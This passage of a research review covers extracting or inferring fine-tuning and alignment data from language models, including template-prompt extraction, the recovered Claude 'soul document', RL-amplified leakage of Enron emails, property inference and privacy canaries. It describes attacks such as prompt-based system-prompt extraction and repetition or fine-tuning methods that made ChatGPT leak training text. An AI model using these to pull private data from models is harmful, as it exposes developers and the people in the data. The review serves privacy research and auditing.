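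The repeated questions are surprising in themselves. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the answers, so nothing directly teaches it to write the questions. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A training step on a question $Q$ and answer $A$ changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that makes the answer more likely. For a small step of size $\eta$, the resulting change in the log-probability of the question is approximately

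$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log P(Q).$$

The two gradients are the directions that most increase the probability of the answer and of the question. If they point partly the same way, their dot product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more likely. The model may also have learned some questions earlier. Records were more likely to reappear if pretraining or the stage after it had included similar text, or if the fine-tuning data contained several versions of the same problem.

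### Training a new model on the output

Barbero and colleagues then tested whether the output was useful as training data. They used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the generated texts and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of them. For comparison, they trained the same model on the original data. The generated set had about 850 million tokens, against 1.3 billion in the original.

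| Benchmark | Original data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The new model roughly matched the original on most tests but was much worse at following precise instructions. Barbero and colleagues suspect the generated set contained too few examples of that task.

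The result shows that a competitor could recover much of the value of a fine-tuning set without obtaining it. It is weaker evidence that the generated records are copies, because invented problems of the right kind might work as well as memorised ones. Magpie had already shown that text produced this way is good training material. The filtering model may also have improved the data.

### Questions from reinforcement learning

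The second model was Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained with PPO from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. Its training data consists of questions with final answers and no reasoning. When prompted with the opening of its template, which includes instructions for solving a problem, the model consistently wrote a question, then reasoning, then an answer. Barbero and colleagues found several training questions word for word among 100,000 outputs. One asked for the quotient of $(3z^4 - 4z^3 + 5z^2 - 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z)$, and the model also gave the answer recorded in the training data.

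PPO does not directly train a model to produce the questions, but when Barbero and colleagues computed the questions' probabilities before and after training, many had risen, in some cases from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. An increase of that size reduces the average number of samples needed to see a question from about 100 billion to about 100,000, which someone who sees only text could feasibly collect. The researchers do not know what causes the increase.

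Reinforcement learning on mathematics may make all questions of this kind more likely after the template, including those absent from the training data. Comparing the training questions with unseen ones could test this, but Barbero and colleagues report results only for the training questions.

They also repeated the retraining experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. They first trained it by reinforcement learning on 57,000 questions from the same source, then sampled 100,000 problems from the trained model. After removing invalid, incomplete and incorrect problems, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of the rest. This second model performed about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as the one trained on the original questions. The result has the same weakness as the OLMo 2 result, since new questions of similar difficulty might have worked just as well.

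### What a near match proves

The only baseline in the two extraction experiments was a shorter opening, containing just the marker that begins every text. Over 1,000 OLMo 2 outputs for each opening, the average similarity to the closest record was 0.857 with the marker alone and 0.892 with the template. The template therefore brings the output closer to the fine-tuning data, but neither experiment tested how close the output comes to records from the same sources that the model wasn't trained on.

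A developer could measure this by setting aside a random half of a dataset, training on the other half, and comparing the model's outputs with both halves. Suppose 20% of outputs had a match above 0.95 in the training half. If 18% also had one in the held-out half, nearly all the matches would reflect the general pattern of the data. If only 2% did, most would reflect particular records. Without such a control, the tenfold undercount is only a difference between two matching rules, and nobody can tell how many of the extra matches are memorised.

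Close matches are also more likely to occur by chance in a large search. Each output's score comes from its best match among almost a million records, many of which are variations on the same problem.

Exact matches are harder to explain this way. The polynomial question contains seven numbers, so if each could take any of 20 values, there would be about 1.3 billion versions. Even if all 100,000 outputs and 100 of the training questions had been questions of this form, the expected number of exact matches by chance would be less than 0.01. Real exercises use some numbers more than others, so the true expected number is higher, but coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. However, the question could also have been in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

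*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. It begins with an extreme case, in which the tester asks a model to repeat a passage. The model copies the prompt, so it reproduces most passages from its training data and reproduces new passages just as often. A careless tester could report the training passages as extracted. The template method avoids this problem because its prompt contains nothing from the record.

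To run the test, the tester collects $N$ controls, which are texts from outside the training data that resemble the candidate in source, format and length. She applies the same procedure to the candidate and the controls and gives each a score, such as the probability that the model completes the text correctly. She then computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}.$$

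If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, $\hat p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A value this low has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring if the candidate was not in the training data and was chosen in the same way as the controls. This guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who applied this cutoff to 50,000 patient questions, all absent from the data, should expect about 250 false positives. A candidate that does not meet the cutoff may still be in the data, since the model may have memorised it in a way that this procedure does not reveal.

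Cooper and colleagues tried the comparison on OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from pages dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the real one exactly. With ten-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, which served as the false positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate was therefore not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single false positive turned out to be text that was in the training data.

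The two groups differ in date, a flaw that also affects the WikiMIA benchmark. The flaw matters less here because the age of a page can hardly explain why a model reproduces 50 tokens of it exactly.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Its prompts contained detailed summaries of each excerpt, the models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contained, and any match of five consecutive words counted. Cooper (2026) criticises the paper in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, saying that extraction claims usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words of English. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. But with so much generated text and no control, the shorter ones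 could be common phrases or could follow from the summary.

Many alignment records are shorter than the 37 words that the usual standard requires. A patient's question such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" is too short to meet that standard, however often the health assistant writes it. To show that a short record was in the data, an outsider would need a record with unusual details, or controls showing that the model rarely writes comparable questions that were not in its data.

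Near matches can still be good evidence if the tolerance is narrow and the tester uses controls. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token continuation. On OLMo 2 32B, this raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the rate for held-out passages stayed near zero. In a similar experiment on a novel, typical edits changed the spacing around a dash or the spelling of a word, which are far smaller differences than those between the two stories about Emily.

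The paper's method uses token probabilities, but a tester who can see only text has to sample outputs instead. If a passage and its near copies together have a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, she needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. If they have a 0.1% chance, she needs about 3,000, and the paper says that estimating that chance reliably takes about 100,000.

Much memorised text never appears in a model's outputs. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compares books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. For 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, the model gave the real text a higher probability than it gave any original passage in the later book. But only 12.3% of the book was likely enough to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and some of the remaining passages would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. Because a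 model can memorise text that extraction fails to recover, a failed extraction is weak evidence that the text was absent from the training data.

### From open models to deployed chatbots

The template method produces its candidates from generated text alone, but the tester must control the format of the prompt. Anyone who downloads an open model has this control. A closed service inserts the template itself, so a user's text always appears inside a user message. Barbero and colleagues tested only open models. They write that an attack on a closed service would have to imitate the template's special markers, which they consider harder but not necessarily impossible.

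Earlier work on extracting training data from deployed chatbots mostly concerned pretraining data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that an unusual repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and output passages from its training data. They had no access to that data, so they checked the passages against a large collection of public web text. Alignment had made such passages rare in ordinary conversations but had not removed them from the model.

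Cooper describes how some of the same researchers later extracted memorised text by a different method, fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. The fine-tuning weakened the model's assistant behaviour, and it then reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles that were in its earlier training data but not in the fine-tuning data.

Most alignment data cannot be looked up because only the developer has a copy, whereas web text can be looked up even if the developer publishes nothing. Outsiders could not verify the best-known extraction of alignment data from a closed model until the developer confirmed it.

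### The document that Claude repeated

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss was trying to get it to reveal its system prompt, the instructions that a service places before a conversation. *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account. Several outputs included a section called "soul_overview", which seemed too specific to be an ordinary invention. Claude models often invent parts of their system prompt, so Weiss regenerated the response ten times. The only difference was one missing remark in parentheses.

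Weiss recovered about 14,000 tokens of a document that explains Anthropic's mission, the values it wants Claude to have and how Claude should treat instructions from different sources. The document was not part of the system prompt. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used it in training to shape the model's character.

The agreement between runs was the main evidence. Suppose nine further runs exactly reproduce a 1,000-token section from the first run. For this to happen even half the time, the model must give each token an average probability of about 99.99%. Models rarely assign such high probabilities when writing original prose. But agreement is weak evidence if a service always picks the most likely token, because it will then repeat an invented document as exactly as a real one.

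Weiss reports that 20 short continuations sampled past the document's apparent end did not agree with each other, which helps answer this objection. If the settings were the same as before, the earlier agreement was not simply a result of how the service picks tokens. The lack of agreement also suggested where the document stopped, and when asked directly, the model identified the same section as the last.

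Another user, starting from a different context, independently obtained some sections that were identical word for word. Weiss also found that Claude Opus 4, released six months earlier, could not reproduce the document, which makes it less likely that any Claude model would write the same text from general knowledge of Anthropic. However, part of the first sentence varied considerably between runs, though this rarely affected the rest of the paragraph.

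None of this proved that the document existed outside the model. Weiss could not rule out "consistent hallucination", though he thought it unlikely. A model can assign high probability to text that no person wrote, and reinforcement learning can make its outputs more alike, as experiments with RLVR have shown. A useful control would have been to request several equally specific documents that did not exist and check whether repeated runs produced matching text for those too.

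Willison had seen the text but did not report on it until Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed it. Askell wrote that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL", meaning supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful". The outputs alone could not establish that Anthropic had such a document, that it had trained Claude on it, or that the extracted text was mostly accurate.

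Anthropic published Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. It is over 35,000 tokens long, about two and a half times the length of the text Weiss recovered. Askell had said in December that the document was still changing, so the published version cannot serve as a line-by-line check on the extraction. Readers who compared the two found passages in the extracted text that the constitution lacks, including repeated references to Anthropic's revenue. They disagreed about whether the model had reproduced the document inaccurately or Anthropic had rewritten it, and only the version used to train Opus 4.5 could settle the question.

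The case shows that outsiders can sometimes recover written principles almost in full through a commercial service, without access to weights or token probabilities. This is much more direct than inferring the principles from a model's behavior. But a long document that a developer uses to shape a model's whole character is probably among the easiest alignment data to extract. Unlike a single preference pair from the health assistant, it has one canonical wording and may appear many times in training.

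### When later training brings out earlier data

Text that a model produces after alignment need not come from its alignment data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models on 1,052 short questions about facts such as a little-known person's birthday. The questions contained no email addresses. Before and after this training, they tested how well the models could recall Enron employees' email addresses from a public collection of the company's emails, which often appears in pretraining data.

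They chose 200 names whose email addresses did not follow an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, last name. For each name, they asked for the address in several ways and counted the address as recovered if any of ten samples was correct. In a second test, they gave no names and asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

| Model | Addresses recovered out of 200 | Real addresses listed unprompted |
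|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 before, 10 after | 0 before, 16 after |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 before, 27 after | 5 before, 65 after |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 before, 74 after | 50 before, 83 after |

The increase doesn't seem to result from fewer refusals or more guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of requests both before and after training, and the share of its listed addresses that were real barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and the models never produced the addresses assigned to those employees.

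The invented addresses are a weaker control than they appear because each combined a fragment of a name with an arbitrary two-digit number, which would be very hard to guess. Real addresses may be easier to guess even when they don't follow the most obvious patterns, for example if they use a nickname. A better control would have used realistic addresses that never appeared online. The table also shows each model at its best point in training, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they typically were. Still, reinforcement learning more than doubled recall in all three models. The experiment covers only one kind of private data from one company, so the effect may differ for other data.

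The result also complicates tests that compare a model with an earlier version. If an address becomes much more likely after reinforcement learning, a tester might conclude that it was in the reinforcement learning data. In this experiment, that conclusion would be wrong for every address. A tester could make the same mistake with a patient's message that the health assistant outputs. The message might come from the company's preference data, or it might come from an old web forum in the pretraining data and appear only because later training made it easier to recall.

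## Inferring properties of the data and of the people who labelled it

A model can reveal overall properties of its training data without repeating any record. Suppose 70% of the patients in the health assistant's data are women. If the model makes up pat
ients' messages, about 70% of them may be written as if by women. A rival could then estimate the share of women in the data by counting those messages.

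### Counting what the model writes

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) introduced PropInfer, a benchmark for this kind of property inference, in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* It uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. The researchers built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, with three sets at each percentage, and fine-tuned three open models on every set.

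Their simpler attack needs only text. The tester gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue as the patient. GPT-4o then labels the patient in each output as female or male, and the tester discards unclear cases. Her estimate of the female share is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{f_i}{f_i+m_i},$$

where $k$ is the number of openings, and $f_i$ and $m_i$ are the numbers of female and male patients in the outputs for opening $i$. If one opening yields 1,200 women, 600 men and 200 unclear cases, its share is 1,200/1,800, or 67%, and the estimate is the average of such shares. Huang and colleagues used three openings with 2,000 outputs each, though for one model 500 outputs were enough to bring the average error below 2 percentage points.

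The other attack requires much more knowledge. The attacker has similar conversations of her own and knows the base model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset. She trains at least 35 comparison models on data with female shares from 20% to 80%. She then generates about 100,000 texts per opening from each model and records how often certain words appear. Finally, she trains a second program to predict the female share from these word frequencies and applies it to the target model. Useful words included "his" and "himself" for some models, and "ovaries" and "spotting" for others.

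Both attacks worked much better when fine-tuning covered the whole conversation than when it covered only the doctor's answers. The table gives the average error over the three shares, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained on | Counting outputs | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Whole conversation | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | Whole conversation | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | Whole conversation | 1.1 | 3.9 |
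| Llama-1 | Answers only | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | Answers only | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | Answers only | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points, so counting did worse than a constant guess for every model trained only on answers. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients that Llama-1 invented were female. After it trained on answers from data with 30% female patients, the attack estimated the share at about 67%, so it was measuring the pretrained model's tendencies. Directly asking the two Llama models for the share gave average errors of 13 to 16 points, which is also no better than guessing.

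Supervised fine-tuning usually trains only on answers, so traits of the people who asked the questions are harder to infer than the content of the answers. Diagnoses appear in both the questions and the answers. When Llama-3 was trained only on answers, estimating the share of each diagnosis by counting outputs gave an error of 1.4 percentage points for mental disorders (5.1% of the data) and 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%). The error for childbirth was 7.7 points, with an estimate of about 3% instead of 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model avoids the subject. They used only one dataset for the diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimates would track changes in the true shares.

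An outsider would face further obstacles. When the attacker built her comparison models from Llama-3 but the target was a Llama-1 model trained on answers, the error in estimating a 30% share rose from 6.9 to 20.2 percentage points, about the same as always guessing 50%. Counting also requires the model to continue a patient's message, which a closed chatbot normally won't do.

### Training a model to show a different share

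*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tests alignment towards a chosen share, although its title could suggest that ordinary alignment hides such shares. The developer picks one property and a target share, such as 50% women, and trains the finished model further until its outputs show that share. With DPO, the developer samples outputs and marks those with female patients as preferred if the model writes too few women, or those with male patients if it writes too many women. GRPO rewards outputs that move the share towards the target.

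For Llama-1 trained on whole conversations, the error from counting outputs rose from 3.5 points to 17.4 with DPO and 13.6 with GRPO. A constant guess had an error of 13.0. The model's score on medical answers barely changed. The error of the word-frequency attack rose less, from 3.3 points to 6.9 with DPO and 8.2 with GRPO. New openings, including role-play, also avoided part of the defence, and the error with them rose from 4.2 points to 11.7 with DPO but only to 7.6 with GRPO.

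The other dataset is a weaker test of the defence. The property to infer was the share of records containing a kidney-function formula, which was 3%, 5% or 7%. Without any defence, counting had an error of 1.0 percentage points, against 1.3 for a constant guess, so there was little leakage to prevent.

The defence can also make the attacker's estimate more accurate, though she would have no way of knowing this. When Huang and colleagues set a 5% target for mental disorders, whose true share was 5.1%, DPO reduced the attacker's error from 2.9 points to 0.6.

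Huang and colleagues evaluated only the two existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about the defence could apply it to their own comparison models. The developer must also decide in advance which properties to hide. The results show that a developer can change the count with little effort, but not that ordinary preference training protects anything. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to conceal demographic bias in training data. Differential privacy is a poor substitute because it limits the influence of a single record, while the share of records with a given property depends on thousands of them.

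### Working back to what the data rewarded

An outsider may care more about what preference data rewarded than about who appears in it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small Pythia models that they had trained with PPO to be less toxic. They had built the original reward themselves, so they could compare the recovered reward with it.

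Their method fits a new reward that scores the aligned model's non-toxic outputs above the earlier model's toxic ones. The reward is a weighted sum of the earlier model's internal activations, so the tester needs access to those activations as well as the text outputs. The abstract reports an accuracy of up to 85% in predicting human preferences, but the detailed results list 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

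These figures come from sorting 500 comments into toxic and non-toxic, which is easier than predicting which of two ordinary answers a person would prefer. Joselowitz and colleagues also knew that toxicity was the target and chose their examples accordingly. An outsider who doesn't know what a model's data rewarded would have to find that out first.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) came closer to text-only access, although the tester still needs outputs from the model before alignment. They collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from before alignment and one from after, and represented them with a separate text encoder. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. On 10,000 labelled comments, the method was right 82% of the time, compared with 77% for a standard method.

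A more basic difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose the health assistant used to give 100-word answers without a warning and now gives 300-word answers with one. Let the reward be $a$ points for a warning plus $b$ points for every hundred words. The new answer scores higher whenever

$$(a + 3b) - b = a + 2b > 0.$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, raters cared only about warnings, and if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, they cared only about length. If $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, they disliked length but accepted it to get the warning. More pairs of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations. The tester needs cases where warnings and length don't go together, such as a short answer with a warning and a long one without.

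Even exact probabilities would leave some ambiguity about the reward. Doubling both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't change which model is best, and neither does adding a fixed bonus to the reward for every response to a given prompt.

In Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments, eight fitted rewards classified comments about equally well, but some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible readings of human preferences, but it is a limitation for someone trying to learn what a particular dataset contained. Patel and colleagues describe their best classifier as the closest to the true reward, but their results table shows it further away than the standard method, with a distance of 0.82 against 0.71.

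### Turning preferences into written principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) describe preferences as written principles. For each preference pair, they ask a language model to propose principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They then merge similar principles, test each one on all the pairs, and keep those that best reproduce the labels. On a dataset whose labels they had deliberately reversed, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the labels when given the extracted principles and 27% without them.

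Ordinary preference data is harder to summarise. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) improved the method and reproduced up to 94% of preferences in data generated from known principles. On real pairs about harmlessness, the method reproduced about 61%, while a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, reproduced 57%. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several sets of principles can fit the same data, and that a good fit doesn't show that the annotators followed those principles.

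An outsider with only the model's outputs lacks the preference pairs that both methods start from. She could pair answers from before and after alignment and treat the later answer as preferred, but the resulting principles would describe every change between the two versions, including those due to demonstrations or RLVR. She could instead ask the finished model to choose between answers, but that would reveal the model's preferences, which may differ from the annotators'. Either way, the principles would be newly worded, whereas Weiss extracted from Claude a document that Anthropic had written.

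### What word choice suggests about raters

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and some researchers blame the people who rated their answers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with Llama 3.2-3B. They gave the pretrained and aligned versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. The pretrained version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the verb "underscore" 4.3 times, while the aligned version used them 51.4 and 124.9 times. Of the 814 words that the aligned version used significantly more often than the pretrained one, 813 were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves.

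The largest percentage increases are unreliable because a rate of 0.6 per million corresponds to about one occurrence in the pretrained model's text. "Radar" and "theanine" are also near the top of the list, although raters are unlikely to favour either. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training because the aligned version had also gone through instruction and safety training.

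Juzek and Ward therefore ran a rating experiment. They generated many versions of each abstract and selected 30 pairs in which the two versions were similar in length, but one used many of the overused words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people in African and South-East Asian countries, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless participants. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

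This is direct evidence that such raters slightly favour the kind of text the aligned model writes. It doesn't show where Llama's raters lived, since people elsewhere might have chosen the same way. Raters also may not treat all overused words alike. The earlier study *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found signs that they respond to "delve" differently from the others, and Juzek and Ward excluded texts containing the best-known examples.

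Training can also amplify a slight preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through how this could happen. If raters prefer one of two otherwise equal responses with probability $p$, a reward model that fits them exactly gives it an advantage of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best model under a drift penalty of strength $\lambda$ then multiplies the odds of that response by

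$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

For a $p$ of 52.4% and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the factor is about 2.6. "Nuanced" became about 85 times as common, so a preference this slight would explain the increase only if the penalty were much weaker or other training also contributed. An outsider who doesn't know the penalty can't infer the strength of the raters' preference from a word's frequency.

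Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, raises the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Sycophancy in a chatbot is therefore consistent with raters having preferred agreement, but it doesn't show how strong their preference was.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters whose working conditions put them under prolonged strain may favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many raters share those conditions, their choices may shift in the same direction, and averaging across raters won't remove the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but have not measured the effect, and most of their evidence of strain comes from content moderation. A chatbot's warmth may also result from a design choice or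 a system prompt, so warmth alone is weak evidence of how a company treated its raters.

### Traces of another model

Another model may have written the training answers, and its habits can be easier to recognise than a rater's. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 (the student) on text from one of five larger models (the teachers), then tried to identify the teacher from the student's outputs. Comparing the overall similarity of the texts was barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52. Checking which teacher best predicted the student's text was also unreliable.

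Sentence structure worked better. A classifier using common four-word patterns of parts of speech, such as article-adjective-noun-verb, identified the teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. On general instructions, the task most like chatbot alignment, short word sequences worked slightly better than these patterns.

These students were small and had one teacher each, and the right teacher was always among the five candidates. A commercial model may have learned from several teachers, including some the outsider hasn't considered. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses 24 larger students, trained from combinations of four base models, three teachers and two prompt sets. One of its methods scores the student's text under each candidate teacher, so the tester needs probabilities from the teachers but only text from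 the student.

A judge's bias towards a student model can also reveal that the judge was the student's teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students' answers. Their score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. The score averages this percentage over both students in a pair.

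The score was 23.6% for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the favouritism doesn't appear for every pair of teachers. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 5.2% when they only chose between existing answers and the students were trained on those choices with DPO. A model that labels preference data may therefore leave a weaker trace than one that writes demonstrations, although the training method also differed between the two experiments.

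Much of the trace is stylistic. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the students' answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. A separate classifier, trained on examples from three students, told their answers apart 82.4% of the time. The judges performed close to chance when asked to recognise their own students.

An outsider could ask several models to rate a chatbot and check whether any of them gives it unusually high scores. Such scores would be a reason to investigate but not proof, since a model may give high scores to a style that the chatbot learned elsewhere.

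### From a group to one annotator

Property inference estimates something about the raters as a group, such as that most of the nurses who rated answers preferred long ones. Attribute inference works out something about a particular nurse, such as that she preferred long answers or specialises in cardiology. A correct guess about her may reflect only what most of the nurses prefer.

Standard preference training makes information about individual labellers hard to recover because it pools their labels and gives the reward model no information about who chose what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. If 24 of 40 nurses prefer one answer to another, the reward model learns the same ranking whichever 24 they are.

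The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons chosen at random. A real company may give all its heart questions to one nurse, so the assistant's answers about hearts could reflect her judgement. An outsider could not connect those answers to a person without knowing how the company divided the work.

Findeis and colleagues inferred individual preferences by writing separate principles for two Chatbot Arena users. Each set explained its own user's choices better than the other user's. But they worked from labels already grouped by user, 9 for one and 12 for the other, and tested the principles on those same labels. None of the studies of model outputs described above recovers a trait of an individual annotator from generated text.

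A convincing demonstration would have to randomise the trait. The company could train many versions of the health assistant, with one nurse's labels favouring short answers in half of them and long answers in the other half. A tester who saw only generated text would then have to tell whether each version was trained on the labels favouring short or long answers. Audits of label privacy use the same design for single labels.

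## Measured lower bounds on leakage from fine-tuned models

An auditor can measure leakage directly by randomly choosing which of a set of records, called canaries, to add to the training data, then testing whether the trained model reveals which ones were added. Most such audits use the model's probabilities, but one recent design needs only its text output. The models in that study were also audited through their probabilities.

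### Canaries that a model can learn

An ordinary record makes a weak canary because a model can often predict much of it without having seen it. Random tokens are unpredictable, but a lightly trained model may fail to learn them. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) use a language model at a high temperature to write canaries that are meant to be less predictable than ordinary records but easier to learn than random tokens.

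Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurously a model picks tokens. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, sampling at temperature $T$ gives that token the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities of two candidate tokens from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. Mitchell and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 3 for realistic internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000, because their private data would be the Enron emails. At a temperature of 0.8, it wrote an ordinary message about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, an email began normally but became incoherent within a few lines, and at 3 even the subject line was partly nonsense. The auditor needs to know the format of the private data but not its content, so she can read and repeat the canaries without exposing anyone.

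For each type of canary, they made 6,000 examples, planted a random half in the training data and held back the rest. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in a single pass over about 466,000 emails, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the main experiments, each planted canary appeared ten times, and together the copies replaced 6.4% of the training emails. A canary's score is its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the original model, so this audit needs logits from both.

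On the highest-temperature canaries, the scores separated the two halves perfectly. The leakage estimate μ (the parameter of the Gaussian curve described earlier) was therefore 7.17, the maximum possible with 3,000 canaries in each half. Random tokens worked less well unless they appeared 30 times.

The best temperature for generating canaries depended on how much the training could change the model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it was 0.8 to 1 with the smallest LoRA matrices and 2 with the largest. With full fine-tuning, the model memorised even random tokens. An auditor who uses unsuitable canaries could therefore find little leakage in a model that leaks a lot.

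Mitchell and colleagues also ran a reconstruction attack that needs only the model's text output. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a canary, has it continue with the most likely tokens, and compares the next ten with those in the canary. The tester then subtracts the number of matches among the held-back canaries to correct for lucky guesses. Temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 worked best for this attack, because a model rarely writes gibberish even if it has partly memorised it.

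### From the model to the text it writes

A company may keep a fine-tuned model private and release only text sampled from it, in place of the sensitive original data. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) audits this kind of release. One of its attacks counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the released text and scores a canary by how common its pairs are there. The paper found that more unpredictable canaries work better for auditing the model itself but have less influence on the sampled text.

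Mitchell and colleagues replaced the counting with a second language model. They sampled 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned model, trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma 3 on them for five passes, and scored the canaries with this new model instead of the target. A canary may slightly change the choice of words and topics across thousands of emails even if no single email resembles it, and training on all of them can add up these small changes. The tester needs only text from the target, because she reads logits only from models she runs herself.

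| Canary | μ, ten copies | Members caught at 1% FPR, ten copies | μ, three copies | Members caught at 1% FPR, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 0.70 | 2.8% |
| Temperature 2 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 0.36 | 2.4% |
| Temperature 3 | 2.52 | 24.3% | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| Real held-out emails | 1.45 | 12.3% | not run | not run |
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% | not run | not run |

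With ten copies of each canary, the text audit gives a μ of about 2.5 for the canaries that the model's probabilities separate perfectly. Perfect separation gives a μ of 7.17, the highest value the audit can report, so the true gap may be larger. With three copies, the text audit is much weaker and the order of the canaries reverses, with the most natural ones leaving the strongest trace, as *The Canary's Echo* would predict. Unusual canaries seem to affect what the model writes only after enough repetition.

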